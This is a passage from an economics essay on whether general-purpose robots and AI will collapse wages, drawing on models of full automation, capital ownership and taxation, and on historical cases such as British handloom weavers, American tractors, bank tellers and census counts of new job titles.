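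Restrepo concedes that the zone would need land and energy, and would have to outbid the AGI economy for them. Thompson and colleagues also object that he compares full automation with no automation, whereas today's economy is partly automated. A farm worker today is productive because of tractors, and if much higher interest rates made tractors more expensive to rent, the zone might not be able to match today's wages. This probably explains much of the gap between Restrepo's result and the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh.

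| Model | Output | Wages | Labour share | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caselli and Manning | Rises | Average rises | Can fall | Long run, no dates |
| Sachs and Kotlikoff | Rises | Fall for the young | Unskilled share falls | About two generations |
| Berg, Buffie and Zanna | Rises | Fall, then recover | Falls | Recovery can take generations |
| Korinek and Suh, full automation | Rises | Collapse | Falls towards zero | 5 or 20 years, by assumption |
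| Restrepo | Grows with computing power | Total ends above its pre-AGI level | Falls to zero | Long run, no dates |

### What comparative advantage guarantees

Economists often reply that people will always have work because of comparative advantage. Even if robots are better at everything, people can still usefully do the work where robots' advantage is smallest.

Suppose a robot can pack 100 boxes or clean 10 rooms in an hour, and a person can pack 10 boxes or clean 5 rooms. The robot gives up 10 boxes for every room it cleans, while the person gives up only 2. The person should therefore clean and the robot should pack, and some trade between them benefits both sides.

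A person can gain from trading with robots and still earn very little. If anyone can rent a robot for $4.20 an hour and it cleans ten rooms in that time, cleaning a room costs 42 cents, so a person who cleans five rooms an hour earns $2.10. That pays for a robot to pack 50 boxes, five times as many as the person could pack in an hour. The person is better off trading, but $2.10 an hour may not cover food and rent.

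Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, discuss a version of the reply that compares people trading with robots to ants trading with humans. The ants have work because the humans' time is valuable. But a robot's time stays valuable only while robots are scarce. Once firms can build another robot for $50,000, an hour of robot time costs $4.20, however useful the robot would be elsewhere.

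Restrepo adds that machines can do at least part of every essential task. If some of these tasks were left entirely to people, their output would stay fixed while the output of machines kept growing. To keep growing, the economy has to use machines for those tasks too. People can still work alongside the machines, but they earn only what it would cost to have machines do the same work.

### Bottlenecks and the human touch

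If robots can do almost all work, pay for some of the remaining tasks could soar. Suppose robots can do everything needed to build a power station except one inspection. Power stations become cheap, people want many more of them, and each one needs an inspector, so inspectors could earn far more. Restrepo calls such a task bottleneck work, meaning work that must expand or become enormously valuable if output is to keep growing. His examples include producing food and energy, and moving goods.

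Trammell and Patel agree that if people remain a bottleneck for some important goods, demand for labour could "go off the charts" and the labour share could even rise. But this high pay lasts only until machines can do the last task left to a group of workers. Restrepo finds that the group's pay then drops to the machine's cost, and that the drop is sudden if better software is what lets machines do the task. Rising wages in a nearly automated economy are therefore poor evidence that pay will stay high.

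Wages for some work have no ceiling because customers want a person to do it. Thompson and colleagues cite athletes as an example, because a machine that runs faster than a sprinter doesn't replace the sprinter. Restrepo doubts that this extends very far. He asks whether parents would refuse a sick child far better medical care because a machine provided it. Most parents surely wouldn't, though they might still want a human nurse in the room.

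Even a small taste for human work could support high pay. Suppose output is 100 and workers get 60 of it. If robots then raise output to 2,000 and people spend just 5 percent of their money on things only people can provide, workers get 100. This is the best case for wages in a fully automated economy, and it requires that the 5 percent share not fall as output grows. Thompson and colleagues note that people have tended to shift their spending towards health care, entertainment and education as they get richer, which would help keep the share up. But Restrepo expects much of this work to be supplementary, meaning that the economy can grow without more of it and without its price rising much, so its share of spending would shrink. The 100 could also be split unequally, as in sport, where a few stars are paid very well and most players earn little.

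### Breakaway

In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (October 2026), Edhan and Hellman worked out a condition for labour income to survive when machines do nearly every task. They treat robots and AI as "artificial labour", which works like a person but which investors can own and multiply. Near full automation, labour income is proportional to the product of three things: the share of tasks that still need people, the boost from technology that makes people better at those tasks, and the effect of other inputs such as buildings and machines.

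Suppose the human share of tasks shrinks by 10 percent a year. If the other two terms together grow by 8 percent a year, labour income falls by almost 3 percent a year and shrinks toward zero. If they grow by 12 percent, labour income rises by nearly 1 percent a year, even as the human share of tasks goes to zero. More generally, labour income collapses if its cumulative losses exceed its cumulative gains by an amount that grows without limit, so a few bad years are not enough to cause a collapse.

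More artificial labour can raise or lower human wages. It lowers them if the elasticity of substitution between human and artificial labour is greater than 1 divided by capital's share of income, where capital excludes artificial labour. If that share is a third, the threshold is 3, almost the same as the 3.03 in Yango's model.

In Edhan and Hellman's model, a job disappears only when machines can do all its core tasks. If machines can do a random 90 percent of tasks, a job with five core tasks has a 41 percent chance of still needing a person. At 99 percent, the chance is about 5 percent. Total labour income can then collapse while average pay per remaining job holds steady or rises. But the same workforce is sharing fewer jobs, and average pay across everyone who wants to work still goes to zero.

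"Breakaway" is when owners can finance automation without workers' savings. Those savings help to finance new machines today, so automation that cuts wages also reduces its own funding. Suppose owners receive 60 of a national income of 100 and save 30 percent of their share, which gives them 18 to invest. If maintaining and extending automation costs 15, they can fund it alone. Edhan and Hellman find that breakaway can persist even when further automation lowers output, as long as that automation moves enough income to owners. They give no date for breakaway, and reaching it doesn't determine what happens to labour income.

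### Who owns the robots

If most income goes to owners of capital, living standards depend on who those owners are. The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel give the American figure as 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. For shares in public companies, it appears to be well over 0.9. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth, and the main asset of many others is a house, which is of little use for making robots.

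Trammell and Patel expect the gap between rich and poor to keep widening, because the rich save more and have access to better investments. They argue that in the past this corrected itself, because machines needed workers to run them, so adding machines made workers more valuable and machines less profitable. Robots that don't need workers would remove that correction. Poor countries would also lose their usual way of catching up, which is to combine cheap labour with imported machines. Trammell and Patel recommend a steeply progressive tax on capital, coordinated worldwide so that owners can't avoid it by moving their robots. They don't claim to know when this will happen.

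Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that capital's share of income can rise without reaching 100 percent. Capital piles up without limit only if new machines always earn more than the return savers require plus the value the machines lose. Fast progress makes robots obsolete quickly. If they lose 30 percent of their value a year and savers want 3 percent, robots have to earn more than 33 percent a year forever. Albrecht thinks the capital share could easily stop at 60 or 70 percent.

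This is a good objection to the 100 percent claim, but a rise from today's 30 or 40 percent to 70 would still be enormous. Albrecht also largely sets aside the case in which robots can replace people completely, saying that labour would then be worthless. The wage ceiling suggests that a worker would still be worth what the robot costs. Obsolescence doesn't raise that cost much. An owner who wants 10 percent interest and expects a $50,000 robot to lose 30 percent of its value in the first year needs it to earn $20,000 that year, or $5.33 an hour once power and upkeep are added.

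Albrecht's stronger point is that the tax can lower wages. If savers insist on a 4 percent return after tax, a 50 percent tax means that machines have to earn 8 percent before it. Fewer machines get built, so workers who use machines produce and earn less. This applies as long as production needs both people and machines, which could be for decades. He cites the economist Basil Halperin, who suggests taxing consumption or land instead. Trammell and Patel have since added that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid back equally to everyone, wouldn't discourage saving. They still want a progressive tax, because a flat one wouldn't stop ownership from concentrating.

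Wossnig simulates several taxes in an automating economy. Without a wealth tax, the wealth Gini settles at about 0.63, and income taxes that pay for a basic income barely change it. A wealth tax lowers it to about 0.15, even though some of the rich hide or move their money. This is hard to believe, since wealth would be far more equal than American incomes are now. The model also assumes that production always runs at full capacity. The simulation is more useful for countries that import their AI. Their licence fees flow abroad, and foreigners gradually come to own about 70 percent of the capital, which a tax on residents' wealth can't reach. Wossnig finds that such a country would have to tax the fees themselves.

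### The horse analogy

Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues ask in *Robots Are Us* whether smart machines will do to people what the engine did to horses. RethinkX thinks they will. The analogy is a fair reply to arguments that rely on comparative advantage. Horses could still pull carts after the engine arrived, and they presumably had a comparative advantage in some task. But once a horse's work was worth less than the cost of its feed and stable, its owner had no reason to keep it.

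Unlike horses, people can own the machines that replace them. Suppose automation raises national income to $500,000 per person and 90 percent of it goes to capital. A public fund that owned a tenth of the capital could pay everyone $45,000 a year. But if wealth were distributed as it is today, a large minority would own almost nothing.

People are also customers, but as in the layoff trap, no single firm has much reason to make sure they have money to spend. Benzell and colleagues find that under certain conditions the lost spending leaves everyone worse off in the long run, unless governments redistribute income carefully. Owners can also buy from one another, so an economy could keep producing a great deal without most people as customers.

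The vote is the most important of the three differences because people could use it to gain the other two. Trammell and Patel discuss the worry that democracy spread because industry needed workers, and could fade once industry no longer needs them. A government with a robot army would also have less to fear from a revolt. Trammell and Patel think people could still keep a share of power, but not by default. Thompson and colleagues worry that the shareholders of AI firms could gain overwhelming political power. If they are right, voters would find it much easier to secure a share of the robots while employers still need their labor than afterwards.

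## What past mechanisation did to workers

British workers had very little power when machines first replaced them in large numbers, between about 1780 and 1850. Before 1832 fewer than one man in ten could vote, and for much of the period the law stopped workers from bargaining together. Employers still needed their labour, however. Britain in these years is the best-documented case of mechanisation in a country where labour was useful but weak, and both optimists and pessimists rely on it heavily.

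### Spinners and weavers

In the early 1700s, hand spinners needed more than 50,000 hours to turn 100 pounds of raw cotton into yarn. By about 1795, factory workers with powered machines needed 300, according to figures in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024). Yarn became so plentiful that merchants needed many more weavers, who still worked hand-operated looms at home. The number of handloom weavers in cotton rose from 108,000 in 1788 to 240,000 in 1820, and many former spinners joined them. Allen's *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom* also traces the weavers' "golden age" to factory spinning. This is a favourable example of the productivity effect, and many economists of the time concluded that machinery would always be as painless for workers.

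The mechanisation of spinning hurt most of Britain's hand spinners. Schneider's *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* estimates that about 700,000 people, or 8 percent of the population, spun wool, cotton or flax by hand around 1770. Nearly all were women. The growth of cotton weaving created work for only about 130,000 people. In 1851, less than 1 percent of the population held the factory jobs that the new machines had created, and more than half of those jobs went to men and boys.

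Nobody counted the unemployed at the time, so Schneider worked from more than 200 written descriptions of local conditions. In 1834, 34 percent of the 1,563 parishes that answered an official survey reported little or irregular work for women, and another 14 percent reported none. Schneider also compared descriptions of the same places around 1770 and in the 1830s. Only one was short of women's work around 1770, but half were by the 1830s. Many women had spun part-time between farm jobs, so 700,000 spinners did not mean 700,000 full-time jobs. A fast-growing population would have made work scarcer anyway, but a number of parishes blamed the loss of spinning without being asked about it.

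The weavers' good years ended soon after 1800. Acemoglu and Johnson report that a handloom weaver earned about 20 shillings a week in 1806, just over 8 in 1820 and just over 6 in 1830. A parliamentary committee calculated that a weaver's weekly income could buy 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds around 1820, averaging over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat.

Judging by Acemoglu and Johnson's own figures, the power loom appears to have been only part of the cause of the fall in handloom weavers' pay at first, though they largely blame it. Britain had 2,400 power looms in 1813 and about 14,000 in 1820, compared with 240,000 handloom weavers, and the early ones were hardly faster than a handloom. Most of the fall in pay came before power looms could have produced much of the cloth. Weaving was easy to learn and cheap to start, and another 56,000 people took it up between 1806 and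 1820 while pay was collapsing. This crowding probably pushed wages down, as it does in Korinek and Suh's model.

The power loom then replaced the handloom weavers. By the mid-1820s a boy minding two power looms could produce up to fifteen times as much as a handloom weaver, and by 1833 Britain had at least 100,000 of the machines. Yet 200,000 or more handloom weavers remained in the early 1830s. Some stayed because they disliked factory discipline, but many had nowhere else to go. Machines had already taken over spinning, the cotton factories were not growing fast enough to absorb the weavers, and factory owners preferred women and children, whom they could pay less. Most of the handloom weavers were gone by the middle of the century, and their pay never recovered.

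In the first half of the nineteenth century, cotton was the most inventive industry in the world. Mill owners and people who bought cloth gained from its mechanisation, but factory workers hardly did. Their real wages fell by about 10 percent between 1806 and 1820 and then rose little until about 1850.

### The Luddites and Captain Swing

The Luddites were textile workers who broke machines in the English Midlands and North, mainly in 1811 and 1812. Their grievances differed. The Nottinghamshire knitters attacked a kind of frame their trade had used for two centuries, because employers were using it to make shoddy stockings at cut rates. The Yorkshire croppers, who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with heavy shears, were fighting machines that replaced them. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the authorities hanged seventeen men at York the following January.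 In a petition of 1817, the croppers said that about a third of them had no work. They had reason to exaggerate, but their trade disappeared within a generation.

Farm labourers had a similar fight over threshing, the work of beating grain loose from its husks. Threshing provided up to half of their winter income. Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786, and farmers began buying it in larger numbers after 1810. A horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive. In 1830 labourers began burning barns and smashing machines in the name of an imaginary "Captain Swing". There were more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties, and the courts passed 252 death sentences, few of which were carried out.

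Bad harvests and poverty also contributed to the riots, so Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tried to isolate the effect of the machines. They used newspaper advertisements and farm surveys to locate threshing machines across more than 9,000 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1 percent of parishes with a machine and 13.6 percent of those without. Farmers might have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, which would hide part of the effect, so Caprettini and Voth also used soil to predict where the machines would be. Heavy clay suits wheat, the only crop that early machines could thresh at a profit. Parishes whose soil predicted more machines also had more riots.

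The effect on unemployment looks modest. Caprettini and Voth give winter unemployment as 7.6 percent where machines had spread and 5.5 percent elsewhere. These figures appear to be the increase from summer to winter, because average winter unemployment in their data was 12.8 percent. But people who lived on a few pence a day couldn't save for a winter without threshing. There was less rioting near manufacturing towns, where labourers could find other work.

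### Engels' pause

Average wages in Britain also lagged behind output during early industrialisation, which suggests that the spinners, weavers and threshers were not just unlucky exceptions. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, found that British output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent. Allen named the early period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845. During the pause, the profit rate roughly doubled and the labour share fell from about 60 percent to about 50 percent.

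These figures are famous, and historians dispute most of them. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, recalculated Allen's output figure and got 39 percent. Estimates of wages vary much more:

| Series | Growth in British real wages, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|
| Feinstein | 12% |
| Allen | 18% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Clark | 46.5% |

If Gregory Clark is right, wages grew faster than output and Engels had little basis for his complaint. Much of the difference between Clark's and Allen's estimates comes from the price index. Allen accepts some of Clark's price data but argues that other parts are worse than the data they replaced. He adds that even Clark's series shows a pause in wage growth, though a less severe one. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf measure annual incomes, and people were probably working more days a year, so some of the 35 percent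 increase was pay for extra work. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either of the more optimistic wage series.

Crafts raises a different objection, about the labour share. The usual real wage compares pay with the prices of what workers buy, but calculating their share of national income requires comparing pay with the prices of everything the country produces. The two sets of prices diverged because British factories made ever cheaper cloth, much of it for export, while workers spent most of their money on food. Crafts argues that, measured correctly, the labour share rose slightly, from 55.8 percent in 1800 to 60.2 percent in 1860, and profits grew at the expense of landlords.

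If so, part of the missing gain went to foreigners who bought cheap British cotton. Workers at home were in much the same position as the household whose rent stays the same while gadgets get cheaper. Crafts finds a milder pause in wage growth, but on his figures the purchasing power of wages still rose by only 11.6 percent in the fifty years from 1770 to 1820.

### Machines, war, food and population

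Machines may not have caused the pause. Britain was at war with France for most of the years from 1793 to 1815, harvests were bad, and food was expensive. After the war, the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports, kept food prices up until 1846. The population also began to grow much faster. Crafts estimates that if wages had responded to population growth as they did in earlier times, real wages would have fallen by about 25 percent by 1820. Compared with that estimate, the 11.6 percent rise is impressive, and machines may have contributed to it.

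Allen attributes the lag in wages to a shortage of capital in Britain. New inventions raised demand for mills, housing and transport. Workers saved almost nothing, so the money had to come from landowners and capitalists. Income shifted towards them, they invested part of it, and by the middle of the century there was enough capital for wages to rise along with output.

Allen tested this with a model of the British economy. When he removed population growth, the pause almost vanished. When he held productivity growth at its pre-industrial rate, the economy didn't grow and inequality didn't rise. His explanation therefore needs both causes. Population growth alone can't explain the pause, because population grew just as fast after 1860, while wages soared. The model reproduces the timing of the pause without any wars or Corn Laws, but they could still have made it worse, since bread was a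 large part of a poor family's budget.

### Tractors and horses

The move off American farms, which George uses as a precedent for what robots will do, went much better than this but took a long time. American farmers had about 250,000 tractors in 1920, 1.6 million in 1940 and 4.7 million in 1960. Over those forty years, the number of people working on farms fell from about 13 million to 7 million. Most of the fall came after 1940, when the war and then the postwar boom provided jobs in towns. During the Depression, many people had stayed on farms because there were few jobs to leave for.

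Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri argue in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (2014) that rising wages were one of the main causes of the tractor's spread. Farming with horses takes a lot of labour, so it became uneconomic once labour was expensive. On this account, farmers bought tractors partly because farm workers, unlike the weavers, had better options.

Farm mechanisation benefited consumers, who got cheaper food, and farmers who could afford to expand. Southern sharecroppers, many of them Black, did badly. In the 1930s the federal government paid landowners to plant less cotton, and many of them evicted tenants and put the money towards tractors. Mechanical pickers harvested less than a tenth of the American cotton crop in 1950 and nearly all of it by the end of the 1960s.

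Horses fared worst of all. American farms had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920, 14 million in 1940 and 3 million in 1960. The decline was gradual partly because early tractors could pull a plough but were too clumsy to weed between rows of growing corn, so farmers who bought one still needed horses. In 1924 International Harvester introduced the Farmall, which could do both jobs. The Farmall and its imitators, known as general-purpose tractors, left horses with almost no farm work.

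### Industries that grew while they automated

Some industries hired more people for a century while machines did more of the work. Bessen (2018), in *AI and Jobs*, studied American cotton textiles, steel and cars. In the nineteenth century, output per hour in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold. On those figures, making the cloth took more than three times as much labour.

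Whether an automating industry keeps its workers depends on how strongly sales respond to price, and Bessen's contribution is to explain why that response fades. When cloth is expensive, people buy one set of clothes and go without everything else. As it gets cheaper they buy a second set, then curtains. Eventually they have all the cloth they want, and a further price cut sells hardly any more. His estimates of the price elasticity of demand show how far this went:

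| Industry | Early estimate | Late estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

After that, every gain in productivity reduces employment. The main branch of the American textile industry had more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. The number in steel fell from more than 500,000 to 100,000. Imports account for some of this, especially since the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of the decline since the 1950s to technology and changing demand.

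The pattern is solid evidence for the optimists, though it is hard to say how far it generalises from three industries. Bessen also assumes in his model that machines make workers more productive without replacing them completely, because he says complete replacement has been rare. *Automation and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) concludes that automation may not cause mass unemployment but may well force workers into "disruptive transitions to new industries".

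### Bank tellers

Bessen's best-known example is the bank teller. Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015) pointed out that the number of American tellers had held steady and even risen slightly as cash machines spread, although Barack Obama had mentioned the machines in 2011 as an example of businesses learning to manage with fewer workers. Bessen (2015) used the case in *Toil and Technology* to argue that technology moves workers into new jobs more than it replaces them.

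The investment firm Finch Capital, in *Innovative technology is displacing workers to new jobs rather than replacing them*, reposted Bessen's explanation. Between 1988 and 2004, cash machines cut the number of tellers in an average urban branch from 20 to 13. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened 43 percent more of them in urban areas. The new branches offset most of the urban job losses but not all, since 13 tellers in each of 143 branches is 7 percent fewer than 20 in each of 100. The national total must therefore have held up for other reasons as well. Finch Capital adds that retail banks in northern Europe cut both branches and staff by 30 to 50 percent, so the American result wasn't inevitable.

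It also didn't last, and Obama, though wrong about the previous thirty years, was roughly right about the next fifteen. The Richmond Fed (2025) reports that the number of American bank branches peaked at more than 90,000 around 2010 and has since fallen by roughly 20,000. *The Case of the Vanishing Teller*, from the Burning Glass Institute, finds that teller employment has dropped by nearly 30 percent since 2010. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Tellers*, counted 339,200 tellers in 2025 and expects that number to fall another 13 percent by 2035, mainly because of online banking. The cash machine had taken over one of the teller's tasks but left people with reasons to visit a branch, and mobile banking has since removed most of them.

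### Two centuries of alarms

People have predicted the end of work many times, and those predictions were wrong in one way but often right in another.

David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. In a chapter added to his main book in 1821, he retracted this view and argued that an employer could profit by moving money from wages into machinery even if the country's total output fell, leaving less to support workers. Acemoglu and Johnson suspect the weavers' distress changed his mind. He had recently joined a parliamentary committee on poverty, and in August 1819 troops had attacked a reform meeting of perhaps 60,000 people in Manchester, many of them angry weavers. But no document proves the connection. The economic historian Joel Mokyr and his coauthors read the chapter more mildly, as a warning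 about the short run from someone who still expected labour demand to recover eventually.

Ricardo was right about weavers, but if he meant his argument to apply generally, he was too pessimistic about the next century. In a letter that year he also wrote that if machinery could do all the work that labour did, there "would be no demand for labor", a claim that nothing since then has tested.

In 1930, John Maynard Keynes called "technological unemployment" a temporary phase and predicted that within a hundred years people in advanced countries would be four to eight times richer and work about fifteen hours a week. He was about right on income but badly wrong on hours. Mass unemployment did arrive in the 1930s, but mainly because spending collapsed, and it disappeared when governments began spending on the war.

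In the early 1960s many Americans blamed automation for high unemployment. A group of scientists, economists and activists warned President Johnson in 1964 that machines would soon need very little human help, and proposed a guaranteed income. A government commission replied in 1966 that technology "eliminates jobs, not work" and that the real problem was weak demand. The commission was right. Unemployment fell from 6.7 percent in 1961 to 3.5 percent in 1969. But this did not help coal miners, whose numbers had fallen from more than 400,000 to about 170,000 during the 1950s, as machines took over loading and customers switched to oil and gas. Many mining towns in Appalachia have been poor ever since.

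In 1983 Wassily Leontief, a Nobel laureate in economics, compared workers with farm horses, which tractors had replaced. Jeremy Rifkin predicted a nearly workerless economy in *The End of Work* in 1995. But the number of Americans with jobs rose from about 101 million in 1983 to 137 million in 2000. Rifkin's prediction was more accurate for American manufacturing, which lost about a third of its jobs between 1995 and 2010, although competition from China caused many of those losses.

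Predictions of permanent mass unemployment have been wrong every time, but predictions of ruin for croppers, weavers or miners were often right. Continued employment across the economy is therefore a poor reason to dismiss a warning about a particular trade. The failed predictions are also weaker evidence about robots than they seem. Most of them failed because there was still a great deal of work that machines couldn't do, which kept people employed. Those forecasters overestimated the machines of their day. Forecasters today may be making the same mistake about robots, but that depends on what the robots can do.

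### Two readings of the record

Mokyr and other optimists point out that machines have displaced people for 250 years, yet living standards have risen enormously and work hasn't run out. Schneider names Mokyr among those who doubt that technology has ever caused large-scale job losses and long-term unemployment. The hand spinners are a serious problem for that claim. They are less of a problem for the broader optimistic view, since Mokyr and his coauthors accept that wages took longer than an average working lifetime to catch up with productivity, so that someone who started weaving in 1800 was old or dead by the time wages rose.

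Carl Benedikt Frey, in *The Technology Trap* (2019), puts more weight on the kind of technology, distinguishing machines that replace workers from machines that make them more productive. In his account, the early textile machines replaced skilled adults and were often tended by children, while the larger steam-powered machines that spread from the 1830s needed skilled operators. Crafts objects that Frey exaggerates how far wages fell behind. From 1770 to 1840, output per worker grew about 1.6 times as much as real wages, compared with the 3.8 times implied by the figures Frey uses. Crafts thinks the bigger puzzle is why such famous inventions raised productivity so slowly. An optimist could reasonably conclude that British workers needed more, or at least better, technology.

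Acemoglu and Johnson add power to the explanation. They argue that workers shared the gains only after new technologies, above all the railways, had created tasks for people in engineering, maintenance and clerical work, and after workers had gained the vote and the right to bargain through unions. As in *Power and Progress*, they treat both changes as choices.

The dates fit railways better than the vote or unions as a cause of rising wages. On Allen's figures, real wages didn't grow between 1800 and 1830, when the first major railway opened, then grew by 0.86 percent a year until 1860. Parliament gave the vote to large numbers of working men only in 1867 and put unions on a secure legal footing only in 1871, so these changes can't have started the rise, though they may have helped to speed it up. From 1860 to 1900 real wages grew by 1.61 percent a year, faster than output per worker. But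 cheap American grain also helped, and Allen's explanation, which is based on capital, doesn't depend on unions.

A smaller case gives better evidence that bargaining power affects how workers fare under mechanisation. In 1960 the dockworkers' union on the American West Coast agreed to accept new cargo-handling machinery, and in return employers guaranteed its registered members against layoffs and paid for early retirement. No such deal was available to the handloom weavers, but the dockworkers could get one because they could still shut the ports.

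Allen (2021), in *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market*, finds a second period, beginning in the 1970s, in which output per worker rose while average real wages stayed flat. By then British and American workers had votes and unions, though unions were weakening. Whatever the explanation, the gap between output and pay can reopen after it has closed.

### From looms to general-purpose robots

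This evidence comes from a handful of episodes, several of which are parts of the same one. In a working paper, Schneider and Hillary Vipond argue that the first Industrial Revolution may be the only precedent large enough to compare with what is coming. One case is enough to show that mechanisation can leave a large group of workers worse off for the rest of their lives while their country gets richer, but not to estimate how likely that is.

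In these cases, displaced workers did well when other work was available nearby that machines couldn't do and that somebody was paying for. American farm workers had factories and offices to go to after 1940. Labourers who lived near an industrial town rioted less. The weavers had very little such work, because machines had already taken over the neighbouring trade. A general-purpose robot could put many trades in the weavers' position at once, with all their workers looking for the jobs that still need people.

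Allen's explanation of how the pause ended has a similar weakness as a guide to robots. In his account, extra capital raised wages because new mills needed people to run them. He estimates the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at about 0.2 in 1810, far below the level of about 3 at which wages start to fall in Yango's model. Trammell and Patel expect robots to remove this need for workers.

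Past mechanisation was slow, which is somewhat reassuring. The power loom took decades to replace the handloom, and the tractor took about forty years to replace the horse, partly because the early machines were bad at much of the work. Early general-purpose robots will probably be bad at much of the work too, and people will keep the tasks that robots can't do, as horses kept the weeding when early tractors couldn't do it. But the number of horses was already falling during that time, and no new kinds of work for them were appearing.

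## How much new work technology has created

Unlike horses, people have had many new kinds of work to move into since 1940. Economists have estimated how many by counting job titles. These counts are the most direct test of the reinstatement effect, the extra demand for labour that new tasks create.

### Counting job titles

In the American census, people describe their jobs in their own words, and clerks match each answer to an index of about 35,000 titles. When an unlisted answer keeps recurring, Census Bureau managers decide whether to add it. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) compared successive editions of the index to identify new titles. "Airplane designer" was added in 1950, "Mental-health counselor" in 1970 and "Technician, wind turbine" in 2010. They estimate that roughly 60 percent of American employment in 2018 was in titles added since 1940. The share was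 74 percent among professionals and 46 percent among production workers.

The Census Bureau doesn't record how many people hold each title, so the researchers had to estimate the numbers. If 30 of an occupation's 50 titles are new and it employs 100,000 people, they count 60,000 of them as doing new work. This estimate may be too high, because a title new to the index probably has few people in it.

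Two checks suggest that estimates based on the share of job titles that are new overstate how many people do new work. For 1940, Autor and colleagues could read what each person had written, and they found only 2.6 percent of workers in titles new to that decade's index. Title shares give 9.7 percent, according to Esposito and Zhang (2026), who split the same data by decade in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*. A 2026 follow-up by Autor's team also used people's own answers and found that 18 percent of American workers between 2011 and 2023 held jobs introduced since 1970, according to the MIT Stone Center's summary, *What makes new work different from more work?* Title shares give about 20 percent in 2018 for titles added since 1990 alone.

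Some errors instead understate the share of new work. The bureau rarely deletes obsolete titles, so the method assigns some workers to old jobs that nobody does any more. The 60 percent figure still looks too high to be a precise measure of actual jobs, but even 18 percent is more than one worker in six.

### Why other estimates are so much lower

Jeffrey Lin, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, got much smaller numbers in a study that a journal published in 2011. The working-paper version, *Technological Adaptation, Cities, and New Work* (Lin 2009), estimates that 8.5 percent of workers in 1980 did work that was missing from a 1965 list of job titles. The share was 8.2 percent in 1990, measured against a 1977 list, and 4.4 percent in 2000, measured against a 1990 list.

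The gap arises mainly because Lin counts the new titles of 10 to 15 years, while Autor and colleagues count those of nearly eighty. If 10 percent of employment moved into new titles every decade, drawn evenly from all the older ones, then after eight decades 57 percent of employment would be in titles created since the start. Lin's figures work out at roughly 5 or 6 percent a decade, which would give 34 to 39 percent over the same period.

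The two sets of data also disagree about particular decades:

| Year | Lin | Autor and colleagues' data, split by Esposito and Zhang |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 8.5% (new since 1965) | – |
| 1990 | 8.2% (new since 1977) | 3.8% (new since 1980) |
| 2000 | 4.4% (new since 1990) | 11.4% (new since 1990) |
| 2018 | – | 9.9% (new since 2000) |

Lin warns that the first column doesn't necessarily show a decline, because the first two figures come from a Labor Department dictionary and the third from the census index. But even though both teams compared census lists from 1990 and 2000 for their 2000 figures, one result is more than twice the other. They presumably used different criteria to distinguish new titles from reworded ones. We therefore can't tell from these counts whether new work is arriving faster or slower than it used to.

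### Which inventions create new work

Autor and colleagues also asked where the new titles came from. They compared the text of every US utility patent issued between 1920 and 2018 with descriptions of occupations. They classed a patent as automation if it resembled the tasks workers perform, and as augmentation if it resembled an occupation's job titles, which describe what the occupation produces. An augmenting patent extends what the occupation can offer. For example, a 1976 patent for an automatic mail-processing machine counts as automation for mail handlers, while a 1999 patent for a method of strengthening fingernails counts as augmentation for nail technicians.

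An occupation with 10 percent more augmentation patents gained new job titles about 2 percent faster over a decade, while automation patents made no clear difference. This weakens the claim that automation itself creates new kinds of work. In these data, new work came from inventions that gave people something new to make or sell. However, the test covers only new titles in the same occupation as the patent. If robots make furniture cheaper and people spend the savings on drama therapy, the new therapists won't be counted as an effect of robots.

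The two kinds of patent also moved employment in opposite directions. Occupations that attract many of one kind usually attract many of the other, and a growing occupation may attract inventors in the first place. Autor and colleagues therefore used breakthrough patents from two decades earlier to predict later ones, on the assumption that nobody could have timed those breakthroughs to suit the later job market. The table shows how much 10 percent more patents changed an occupation's employment over a decade:

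| Kind of patent | 1940–1980 | 1980–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | +0.52% | +0.28% |
| Automation | −0.28% | −0.51% |

Augmentation seems to have created fewer jobs after 1980 than before, and automation seems to have removed more. The early estimates are imprecise, and the −0.28 percent could easily be zero. Autor and colleagues consider their measures too new to draw a firm conclusion about the trend. The estimates also compare occupations with one another, so a negative number means that employment in an occupation fell relative to other occupations, not that the country had fewer jobs.

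The evidence on where new work appeared is firmer. Between 1940 and 1980, new work was spread across the economy much as existing jobs were, and plenty of it was in middle-paid factory and office work. After 1980, much less appeared in production, construction, transport and clerical work. New professional jobs made up the difference for people with degrees, while most of the replacement work for people without degrees was in low-paid health and personal services.

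Robots may automate more work than they augment. Patents in engineering, construction and mining lean most towards automation, while those in instruments and information technology lean most towards augmentation. A general-purpose robot draws on both groups of fields, so the record of either is only a rough guide.

### What the headline figure leaves out

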